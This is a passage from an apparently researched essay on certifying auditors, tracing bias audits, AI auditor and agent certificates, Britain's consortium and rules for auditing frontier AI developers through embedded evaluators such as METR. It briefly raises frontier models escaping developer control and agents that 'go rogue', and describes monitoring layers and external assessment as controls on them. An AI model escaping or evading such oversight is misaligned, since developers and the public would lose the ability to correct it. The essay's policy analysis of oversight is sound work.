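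The experiment cannot show how much each part of the package contributed. If the plant neither chose nor paid the auditor, the auditor would have had no reason to please it, but without repeat measurements could have invented numbers to save effort. With repeat measurements alone, an auditor would have had a reason to be accurate, but also a reason to please the plant to get next year's work. The higher fee may also have mattered, since many plants had been paying less than a proper audit cost. The accuracy bonus began only in the second year, when auditors also had a year's experience of repeat measurements. Researchers would need to test all eight combinations of assignment, central payment and repeat measurement to separate the effects of just these three parts, which would leave about 59 plants in each group.

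One defence of client-pays is that auditors need to protect their reputations. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), by the same four economists, found that some auditors in Gujarat did good work under the old system. These auditors seemed to earn somewhat more, though the estimates were imprecise, and the board imposed fewer costly penalties on their clients. Reputation therefore had some value, but not enough to make honest reports the norm.

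In 2015 the pollution board adopted part of the reform, issuing new rules for environmental audits that included the random assignment of auditors. In August 2025 India's environment ministry issued rules for a national system of environmental auditors, which also provide for random assignment. The national rules require auditors to pass an examination but exempt those who qualify through past experience.

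Random assignment alone is a smaller change than the one the researchers tested. No one seems to have published a measurement of false readings since random assignment became permanent, and plants have since had years to get to know the auditors they might get. The method also suits pollution unusually well, because an engineer can return to the same chimney and measure again, while an opinion on a company's accounts is much more expensive to check.

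### Whether exempt founders change a profession for decades

Nobody appears to have measured whether professions whose founders exempted themselves from a test have different norms decades later from professions whose founders took one. The internists come closest to a controlled comparison of exempt and non-exempt members, but researchers studied their patients and did not track how the internists voted on professional rules. The internists were also not founders, since ABIM was more than fifty years old in 1990. For auditors, the nearest evidence on quality is the English institute's disciplinary record, which combines cases of bad work with cases of unpaid fees.

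Two of the five founding choices, who governs the profession and what a favourable opinion claims, have hardly been studied in this way. No experiment has varied either one while keeping the profession's other rules the same.

The early history of American accounting would allow a partial test of whether waivers slowed later reform, because states granted them on very different terms. A historian could calculate what share of each state's first certificates went to people who had not sat an examination, then check whether states with a high share took longer to adopt the national examination or to require a college degree. With fewer than fifty states, the results would be rough. States that gave generous waivers may also have had weaker professions to begin with, which could explain slow reform just as well.

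The minutes of the English institute's council might contain more evidence about members' motives. If they record how members voted on the ten-year route between 1893 and 1904, a historian could check whether those who had entered without an examination defended the route longer than those who had passed one.

A new certifying body could collect better evidence by admitting its founders on experience but still asking them all to sit the first examination, with only an outside researcher seeing the scores. After ten years, the researcher could check whether the founders who failed had made more professional mistakes than those who passed, and whether they had voted differently on the rules for newcomers.

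## The first AI auditors and the bodies that want to certify them, 2021 to 2026

The first AI auditors started work before anyone had certified them. A New York City law created much of their early business but set no requirements for what an auditor had to know. Training firms, older professional associations and accountants have since begun to offer certificates for people, companies and products. Each stands to gain if its certificate becomes the one clients ask for.

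### Bias audits in New York City

New York City passed Local Law 144 in November 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job candidates must get an independent bias audit of the tool every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones.

The city's rules are fairly strict about independence. An auditor cannot have helped build, sell or use the tool, cannot work for the employer or the tool's vendor, and cannot have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor. The rules require no examination, experience or registration, so newcomers such as BABL AI, which specialises in auditing algorithms, could compete with firms such as DCI Consulting, which had long tested hiring methods for discrimination.

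The audit work can be simple. If a tool advances 40 per cent of the men who apply and 30 per cent of the women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The employer must publish that figure, but the law sets no pass mark. A tool that picked candidates at random would score close to 1, even though it ignored their qualifications.

Few employers published an audit. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. An employer without a report was not necessarily breaking the law, because it could decide for itself whether its tool influenced hiring enough for the law to apply. Enforcement was weak. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

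Many of the practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed thought the impact ratio was a poor measure of a tool's risks, though some still valued the law for making audits more normal. The law's poor results are little evidence about open entry, because its vague scope and weak enforcement would have undermined it even if every auditor had passed a hard exam.

### Certificates for AI auditors

Several bodies now train or certify individuals. ForHumanity, a non-profit, writes criteria for AI audits. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) had certified privacy specialists for years before it added a certificate in AI governance. ISACA, the computer auditors' association, launched its Advanced in AI Audit certificate in May 2025.

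| Certificate | What a candidate must do | Older certificate required | The body's other interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForHumanity certified auditor | Pass a foundation examination and one on the audit scheme | No | Writes the audit criteria |
| BABL AI auditor certificate | Complete online courses and a final assessment | No | Sells AI audits |
| IAPP AI governance certificate | Pass an examination | No | Sells training and membership |
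| ISACA Advanced in AI Audit | Pass an examination | Yes | Sells training, membership and other certificates |

When ISACA launched its certificate, applicants had to hold its main certificate, the CISA, or another recognised audit qualification, such as certified public accountant. A machine-learning researcher who had spent five years testing models could not apply without first earning one of these. ISACA can reasonably say that auditors need to know how to gather evidence and stay independent before they specialise. But the requirement also steers people towards ISACA's older certificate and treats technical skill as something to add to an audit career.

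None of the four bodies appears to have exempted experienced people from its test, as ISACA did for the CISA in 1978 and for its technology risk certificate in 2010. An association with many certified members may have less need for an exemption now, because it can sell them a second certificate. BABL AI and ForHumanity have no such members, so their decision to test everyone is more notable.

Like Frank Broaker in New York, BABL AI both teaches candidates and examines them. It also audits AI systems, so it may certify people who later compete with it. Its staff have probably done more AI audits than most examiners elsewhere, which is an advantage for students. But employers have only BABL AI's own assessment to show that its graduates are competent.

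The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors offers training and a code of conduct. IAPP's certificate covers how an organisation should govern its AI, which is useful to an auditor but is a different job from auditing AI. The same is true of several courses that auditors take in data science, cybersecurity and internal audit. The UK government found in 2025 that firms mostly trained their AI auditors in-house, because outside courses cost a lot and taught little of practical use.

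### Certificates for companies

ISO published its standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, which examines the company's policies, records and risk assessments. The certification body can seek accreditation from a national accreditor. In 2025 ISO added a standard for certification bodies, ISO/IEC 42006.

Accounting firms entered this market early. Schellman, an American accounting firm that specialises in computer security and compliance, was the first certifier approved for the standard by the American accreditor ANAB. Aprio, another accounting firm, gained accreditation in July 2026 (O'Bannon, 2026, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*). In Britain, UKAS was still running a pilot in September 2025.

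The scheme deals better than most with the problem of who examines the first certifiers. An accreditor with decades of experience in other fields can check a certifier's procedures, even if nobody has yet certified many AI companies. The accreditor cannot easily check whether the standard makes AI safer, and many of Groves and colleagues' interviewees doubted that it does.

### An insurer's standard for AI agents

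AI agents, which act on a user's behalf by sending messages, changing files or buying things, have their own standard, AIUC-1. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) describes AIUC's plan to insure companies against the harm their agents cause.

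AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it had become the first authorised auditor. AIUC tests a company's AI agent with thousands of hostile scenarios and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects evidence about the company's controls and writes the report. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, which matters because an agent can change with each new model.

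In the AIUC-1 scheme, AIUC holds most of the roles that other schemes divide between organisations. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares the certification with ISO/IEC 42001 and with SOC 2, a report in which an accounting firm gives an opinion on how well a supplier protects its systems and customers' data.

| Role | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
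| Writes the criteria | International committees | The American accountants' institute (AICPA) | AIUC, with outside contributors |
| Examines the client | Certification body | Accounting firm | AIUC and an authorised auditor |
| Issues the result | Certification body | Accounting firm | AIUC |
| Approves the assessor | National accreditor | State boards license accounting firms | AIUC |
| Insures the client's losses | Not part of the scheme | Not part of the scheme | AIUC sells the insurance |

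The vendor pays in all three schemes. Under AIUC-1 it also chooses its auditor and decides which of its products counts as the agent, since the standard does not define the term. A buyer could see the certificate and assume it covers a tool the auditor never examined. Zeltser advises checking which agent, model versions and data the audit covered.

Zeltser also cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings that bond issuers pay for. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC. This is a better defence than credit raters could offer, since they had no such stake in the bonds they rated.

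Whether the defence holds depends on how much of each loss AIUC keeps. Suppose it charges $50,000 for a certificate and has ten weak applicants, each 5 percentage points more likely than a sound one to cause a $5 million claim. Certifying all ten would bring in $500,000 but add $2.5 million to expected claims, so an insurer that bears the whole loss should refuse them. If it has passed 90 per cent of the risk to other insurers, its share of the extra claims is only $250,000, so it gains by certifying them. These figures are invented and leave out premiums. AIUC also lacks this incentive to refuse weak applicants when a vendor buys a certificate without the insurance.

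Other organisations joined the scheme quickly, some of them in more than one role:

- The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, had helped develop AIUC-1. In June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added the certificate to its public registry.
- Fieldguide (2026), which sells software to auditors, obtained a certificate for its own agents, and its software also supports AIUC-1 audits.
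- KPMG became the first of the four largest accounting firms to have one of its AI products certified.
- Coalfire (2026), a cybersecurity company, gained provisional accreditation as an auditor in May, and the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) gained full accreditation in November.

Such overlaps are common in a young field, where the few people who understand a standard usually helped write it. But they mean that much of the praise for AIUC-1 comes from organisations that sell services around it or display its certificate.

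In October 2026, AICPA joined AIUC in offering a SOC 2 report combined with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). AIUC benefits from AICPA's reputation, and AICPA gains a product its members can sell before another profession claims the work.

The accountants are meanwhile revising SOC 2, their half of the offering. O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, reported that the AICPA would take comments on the new criteria until 15 January 2027. KPMG had told clients to expect changes that cover AI. Outsiders therefore have a few weeks left to influence criteria that thousands of suppliers may have to meet.

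### Britain's consortium

The UK government chose to build a profession before any certificate had become dominant. In its 2025 roadmap, it weighed three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certify or register the people who do it, certify the processes they use, or accredit their firms. It preferred to start with people because standards for AI testing were still new, and certifying a process might suggest that experts agreed on it when they did not. Certification can also be slow. Under one international cybersecurity scheme, companies had waited an average of six months to a year for a certificate.

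But examining people has the same weakness, because the examiners must also decide which methods are right. Bite-mark analysts passed demanding tests in a technique that did not work. The roadmap partly allows for this, since it describes an immediate regulator for the profession as premature and recommends starting with a code of ethics and an agreed list of skills. A certificate or register would come later, perhaps starting with auditors, whose work is more mature than the rest of the field.

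The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026 for an initial year. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads it and has published its five workstreams and what each should produce in that year.

| Workstream | First-year task |
|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | A framework of what practitioners need to know and do |
| Ethics and registration | A voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people |
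| Information access | A list of what assessors need to see for each type of work |
| Data standards and international links | Recommendations on standards and on recognition abroad |
| Building the profession | Recommendations on growth and a path to formal recognition |

Information access may prove the most useful of these. An auditor may need the training data, the model itself or only the company's documents, depending on the claim being tested. Companies often refuse access because they fear losing trade secrets or do not know what an auditor needs. Qualifications do not help an auditor who cannot see the system, so a clear list of the information auditors need would help good auditors even if the government never created a register.

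Besides BCS, the core members are UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and the computer scientist Wendy Hall. No AI assurance firm, AI developer or accountancy body has a core seat, although the vice-chair, BCS's chief executive Sharron Gunn, is a chartered accountant. No trade union, consumer group or patients' group has one either. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a public-interest research body, comes closest to representing people affected by AI decisions.

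Companies can also take part through an advisory group. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) explains that the trade association leads this group for companies that build, buy and deploy AI, and wants their views in every workstream. There are also observers. The advisory group's influence will depend on whether the core members usually accept its advice.

Unlike the founders of the English accountants' institute, practitioners who set the entry rules and admitted themselves, the firms that will do most of the AI assurance work do not control the first drafts. The drawback is that fewer people in the core group audit AI day to day, so the group could write a framework that seems sensible but fits the work badly.

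The core members also have their own interests. BCS sells professional registration and had called for a register of AI assurance professionals before it took the lead. BSI sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets. UKAS would have more organisations to accredit if formal certification spread. All of them also know the official forecast that the British market could grow from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion in 2035 if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. A techUK director quoted at the launch expected about sixfold growth, less than a third of the growth in the official forecast.

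The published tasks leave open how the first people on a register would qualify. If the consortium recommends registration, it will have to decide whether experienced auditors must sit a test, submit examples of their work or only sign the code. Those who sign early may expect to keep their status when a test is introduced.

### Who should certify whom

Between November 2024 and February 2025, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people, including the heads of ForHumanity and BABL AI and others from IAPP, auditing firms, standards work and METR, which evaluates frontier developers' models. Nearly all thought that some kind of certification or accreditation would help, but they disagreed about who should provide it, and many suggested their own organisation.

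When people favour their own organisation, that is weak evidence of greed, since people often join an organisation because they think it does the job well. But it makes their recommendations about who should govern less useful. The same caution applies to the interviewee working on audit certification who wanted mandatory annual audits from 2027. These audits might well improve AI systems, and they would certainly increase demand for certified auditors. Participants generally agreed that a government or national accreditation scheme should back whichever body does the certifying.

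One participant doubted that everyone needed a certificate, saying that many people "in the trenches" already had the expertise. The study warns that if none of them get certified, clients might come to see a certificate as a mark of inexperience, because only newcomers would hold one. A certifying body would then be tempted to certify the experienced people through an exemption, as ISACA did for its risk certificate in 2010.

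Another participant suggested separate certificates for experienced practitioners and beginners. This could work if the senior certificate required a harder test, such as finding faults in a real system. If it required only years of experience, it would in effect be a grandfather clause.

The study recommends modular certificates, so that someone could qualify in technical testing, legal analysis or risk management without having to master all three. A client would still have to work out which modules a job needs. One participant said that some existing certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it was hard to tell them apart.

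The government had looked to older fields for help before the roadmap. In 2023 CDEI, then the government's centre for data ethics, published *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains*, which drew on talks with experts in areas such as nuclear safety, medical devices and cybersecurity. The paper's main lesson was that certification depends on its context and was consistently one of the last parts of a governance system to mature, after principles, standards and ways of testing against them. The other five were to build a broad community, balance flexibility with robustness, keep schemes adaptable and open, consult widely, and keep monitoring how a scheme performs.

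CDEI wanted people to discuss certification while standards were still developing, so that the two would fit together. The market has moved faster than CDEI planned. ISO/IEC 42001 was still awaiting approval when CDEI wrote, but companies could buy accredited certificates against it before the British consortium first met. Whatever the consortium recommends in 2027 will have to compete with certificates that clients already recognise, which may be difficult even if it is better.

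### Accountants or a new profession

These rival certificates reflect a dispute over which profession should do AI assurance. Accountants say they already know how to give an independent opinion on something a client has made. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* argues that AI has a trust problem and that certified public accountants have the credibility and skills to address it. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* reports that a joint paper by the American and Canadian accountancy institutes calls the profession ideally positioned for this work. PwC (2025) was already selling a service called Assurance for AI.

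The case rests mainly on rules that accountants have built up over a century. These rules require them to stay independent of a client whose systems they assess, keep evidence for their conclusions and submit to discipline. Accountants also have a general standard, ISAE 3000, for assurance on subjects other than past accounts. It lets a practitioner give either reasonable assurance or a weaker, limited kind, provided that suitable criteria exist to judge the subject against.

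AI assurance often lacks suitable criteria. An accountant can compare a company's revenue with accounting rules, but no comparable rules define how often an agent may reveal private data and still count as safe. In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), Esther Mallowah, the institute's head of technology policy, says that ISAE 3000 can apply to AI assurance but that it is open to debate whether the standard is sufficient.

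Some accounting firms are equally frank about the limits of SOC 2. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* points out that traditional SOC reports do not check a model's logic or bias. The firm sells an alternative in which it runs tests agreed with the client and reports the results. Under American standards, an accountant who does this gives no overall opinion. That is an honest solution while criteria are missing, but the client helps to choose the tests, and a reader who sees good results may not notice which tests were left out.

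People who favour a new profession stress how different the technical work is. An AI model can give different answers to the same question, and a small change in wording can change its behaviour. Evaluators therefore need to design prompts, run them many times and understand the statistics. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees thought that even the methods for testing AI agents and earlier generative models were "80% non-overlapping". By that estimate, an accountant who had learned to test chatbots would need mostly new methods to test agents.

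Accountants can reply that technical skill alone does not produce honest reports. In Gujarat, the same auditors took accurate readings at plants assigned to them and filed false ones for plants that hired them. This is a strong argument for rules on independence, but a weaker one for accountants in particular, because their clients also choose and pay them. Accountants quoted by the Journal of Accountancy have themselves warned that promises of "fast and easy" SOC work threatened its quality and objectivity.

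The two kinds of work also provide different evidence, and a buyer who will rely on an agent for a year needs both. If an agent fails none of 3,000 hostile test scenarios, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that it fails fewer than one such scenario in 1,000. An agent that met 100,000 of them a month could still fail nearly 100 times. The result also applies only to the version tested. An auditor of the company's controls can check whether staff repeat the tests after every update and act on the failures, but learns little from signed procedures about how the agent behaves.

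Accounting firms can fill gaps in their technical skill by hiring engineers, as they already hire actuaries. But a mixed team still needs someone to sign the report, and that person's profession usually decides what evidence is enough. Engineers will work for accounting firms if the law or the market requires an accountant's signature, but if a technical evaluator can sign, accountants will be one kind of specialist among several.

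Large firms also have an advantage. One interviewee thought the audit requirements of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, were so demanding that they had in effect left the market to the four largest accounting firms. Unlike a company of ten evaluators, these firms can put dozens of people on an audit and pay damages if they get it wrong. But they also sell advice on adopting AI, often to the sort of company that might buy assurance. In CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI*, the organization's head of research says many accounting firms are still only exploring AI assurance. They may win the market through their reputation in other work before they have much experience in this field.

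The joint offering from AICPA and AIUC is a compromise in which accountants examine the company's controls and AIUC tests the AI agent. The accountants must follow professional rules on independence and answer to state boards for their work. No comparable outside body oversees AIUC's technical testing, and AIUC sells insurance to the same clients.

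## The first rules for auditing frontier AI developers, 2025 to 2026

The bias auditors and certifiers described so far mostly work for employers and software vendors. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, are harder to check. Their models might escape the developer's control or help someone build a weapon, and much of the evidence about them is secret. Until recently these companies could decide whether to let outsiders assess them. Since 2025 the European Union, the state of Illinois and the White House have each drawn up first rules for outside assessors, and two developers have negotiated their own terms.

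### Who must hire an auditor in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. It made Illinois the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York already had similar laws on frontier models, but advocates had failed to get an audit requirement into either (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

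The bill met little opposition. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the state senate passed it 52 to 5 and that the house passed it 110 to 0 six days after receiving it. Pritzker, quoted in the Daily Herald, said that Congress and the president should have passed such a law themselves.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly audit of each "large frontier developer". A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later.

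From the same day, each of these developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft and manages models that only its own staff use.

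The auditor checks whether the developer has kept to these requirements, but the developer sets its own thresholds. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model correctly answers 80 per cent of a set of questions about dangerous viruses. The auditor can check that staff ran the test and added the safeguards at 80 per cent, but the act does not tell the auditor to consider whether 60 per cent would have been wiser. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported disclosure to independent verification. The verification is independent, but the developer still writes most of the requirements that the auditor checks.

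The audit also doesn't cover incident reporting, though outsiders might expect it to. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but this requirement is in a different section of the act from the one the auditor examines. Oddly, a developer may comply with a federal law instead of the Illinois act only if the federal law requires auditors to examine incident reporting.

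### Competence, money and access

An auditor in Illinois needs "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. The act sets no examination, minimum number of years or register, and no official approves the auditor in advance. One earlier contract with a few specialists could plausibly be enough for a firm to qualify. The Illinois test has no closing date and is looser than New York's waiver of 1896, which required a year in practice. Its one advantage over the test that credit raters faced is that a newcomer can meet it by hiring the right people, without already being well known.

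The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but a developer that dislikes a report can hire a different auditor the following year. The act doesn't require developers to rotate auditors. It also lacks a rule like the Pentagon's, which bars assessors from judging a contractor they helped to prepare, so the firm that drafted a developer's framework might later audit it.

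The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published. But it may require auditors to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense for documents that a foreign intelligence service would like to steal, but they make it harder for auditors to keep evidence for their conclusions. Without that evidence, a second auditor cannot check the first one's work.

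The report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and list the staff involved and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary that it writes itself. It may redact what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes the kind of information it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy.

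Much of this wording will acquire a meaning only when somebody applies it.

| What the act requires | What the first auditors will have to settle |
|---|---|
| "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | Which standards apply, since those for company accounts do not cover tests of AI models |
| "Demonstrated competence" | How many specialists a firm needs, and in which fields |
| No "financial interest" in the other party | Whether consulting fees or free computing credits count |
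| Access to "reasonably necessary" materials | Whether auditors may test the models themselves and interview staff |
| A finding of substantial compliance | How many lapses, and how serious, a developer may have |

The last row may matter most. Suppose a developer releases eight models in a year and, for one of them, runs a required safety test a week after release instead of before it. One auditor might find substantial compliance and another a material deviation. With so few developers to audit, the first few audit opinions will make up the whole body of practice, and later auditors will find it awkward to be stricter than the people they learned from.

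A court could correct a lax reading. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to have a proper audit, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Judges might then have to define an adequate AI audit, as the English Court of Appeal did for company audits in 1896. But a first penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of even the smallest company covered. The act sets no penalty for a careless auditor and gives members of the public no right to sue under it. The Illinois auditors get a guaranteed market without the liability to investors that American auditors took on when they got theirs in 1933.

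### Can a law create the profession it needs?

NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, objects that the act requires a profession that does not exist. This is true in the sense that nobody has yet audited a developer under the act, and no recognised body accredits anyone to do so. Companies might therefore pay for reports that mean little but that the public takes as proof of safety.

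A legal duty to be audited may create the profession, because people will train for work that somebody must pay for. MultiState points out that Illinois's 2028 start date gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise. The Pentagon's scheme partly supports this argument, since it too began without qualified assessors and later gained dozens of authorised firms. But its full examinations took more than two years to open, and Illinois has not planned any.

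Illinois needs far fewer people than the Pentagon's scheme, which requires tens of thousands of assessments a year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five. If each audit took eight people four months, five audits would take 160 person-months, or about 13 people working full time for a year. These staffing figures are invented, but even if they are too low by a factor of five, the country could probably find the people.

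But a small market may never support more than three or four firms, and a state would find it hard to disqualify a poor auditor if the alternative were none, as the SEC found with credit raters. New York City's bias audit law is also a warning, because it produced auditors but few published audits. So NetChoice's objection is a weak argument against having audits, but a better one for treating the first auditors as provisional. The legislature could still do this before 2028, for instance by requiring every auditor to qualify again after three years.

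### An accord without a definition

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes effect sooner but contains even less about the assessor. President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the accord's four layers of control. A company should:

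- monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use;
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that problems get fixed.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only a start.

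Desai objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then keep the same promise with very different assessments. One might give a team of specialists months of access, while the other might hire the firm that designed its controls and ask it to look at two of them. Desai's company would gain from stricter definitions, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

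The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the companies under assessment would write the criteria for their own assessors. All six would benefit from criteria that are easy to meet, although they know their models better than anyone else and, as competitors, may catch one another's evasions.

In December the companies agreed dates with the government's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

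| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Each company must hire its auditor at least a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor will apply. An auditor who arrives early could help improve the standards, but would later have to judge its own advice. A company can choose an auditor whose methods it likes and then write standards to suit those methods. Companies have not agreed on a date by which the auditors must finish.

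The task force started work in October with a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That deadline falls in early 2027, which would be a convenient time to add the missing definitions.

### What Europe and Congress would do differently

The European Union has gone further in defining an acceptable evaluator. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to test for serious risks themselves and to have independent external evaluators do so too. The evaluators must know the risk they test for, have technical skill and experience in testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets.

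The code also deals with NetChoice's problem. A signatory may go without an external evaluator if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint a qualified one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This spares companies from hiring someone unqualified to meet a deadline. But the company runs the search and judges the candidates, so a company that would rather not be tested has a reason to judge them all unqualified. A second exemption covers models that are similar to, or safer than, one whose risks the company has already assessed.

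Companies choose their evaluators under the code, but the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, who would answer to the Commission and not the developer. How often the Commission can use this power depends on how many staff it has, and some AI experts have urged it to enlarge its AI safety unit to 100 people.

Private bodies have filled in some of the detail. METR (2025), a non-profit evaluator, released a sample safety framework based on the code for any company to copy. It includes a section on independent external assessors. The sample saves companies work and may raise their standards. METR also assesses some of those companies, so it may later examine the kind of document it has helped to write.

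American lawmakers are considering more direct control. A House discussion draft of June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and protection for whistleblowers. By 4 December there were three main proposals in Congress, none of them law, as Transformer reported that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in other ways:

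- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

Government evaluators would remove the developer's power to choose its assessor. In its June comments on a separate proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology argued that because there are only about five laboratories to assess, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. The small number of laboratories makes this argument more persuasive than it was in 1933, when a government service would have needed hundreds of accountants. But Colonel Carter's doubt about recruitment still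 applies, because the government would compete for staff with some of the world's richest companies.

The institute also saw a weakness in the proposal it was reviewing. A government centre would have to test each model before release, but it could not stop the release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so a short-staffed centre would do little to hold developers up. If an evaluator can block a model, as under the three bills now in Congress, its delays would hold up releases, which would give developers a reason to lobby for more staff or for weaker tests.

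None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. If Congress passed one that required substantially equivalent "independent third-party audits", the Illinois agency could accept it in place of the state's own rules. The Illinois act does not define a third party, so it is unclear whether government evaluators would count.

### Terms that companies and evaluators agreed themselves

Two of the accord's signatories have already let outsiders in. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. Their daily work is similar, but they lack the examiners' authority because METR is there by Anthropic's agreement, whereas a bank cannot send its examiners away.

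OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covered agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, which probably makes it easier to assign specialists to particular questions, but a problem outside every scope may go unexamined. METR's wider access at Anthropic gives its staff a better chance of finding something nobody had thought to ask about. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

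Both companies let these assessors publish unfavourable findings. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because if an assessor finds a fault the week before a release and publishes three months later, customers will have relied on the model in the meantime.

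METR's first results at Anthropic show what such terms can lead to. On 5 November, three weeks after the announcement, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also contradicted its client more openly than most company auditors do, saying publicly that a risk report Anthropic had issued in August understated this acceleration.

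However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers to speed up. That may well be a good reason, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the central point. Even a short redaction can remove what a reader would most need to check the conclusion. A second assessor with the same access could check the evidence without making it public.

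The assessors are funded differently. METR's policy has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free computing credits from them. This removes the usual incentive to please a paying client, but METR still needs each company's permission to evaluate its models again. An evaluator whose reputation depends on access may hesitate to risk losing it, much as an audit firm hesitates to risk losing a fee. METR's public criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that it has resisted this pressure so far.

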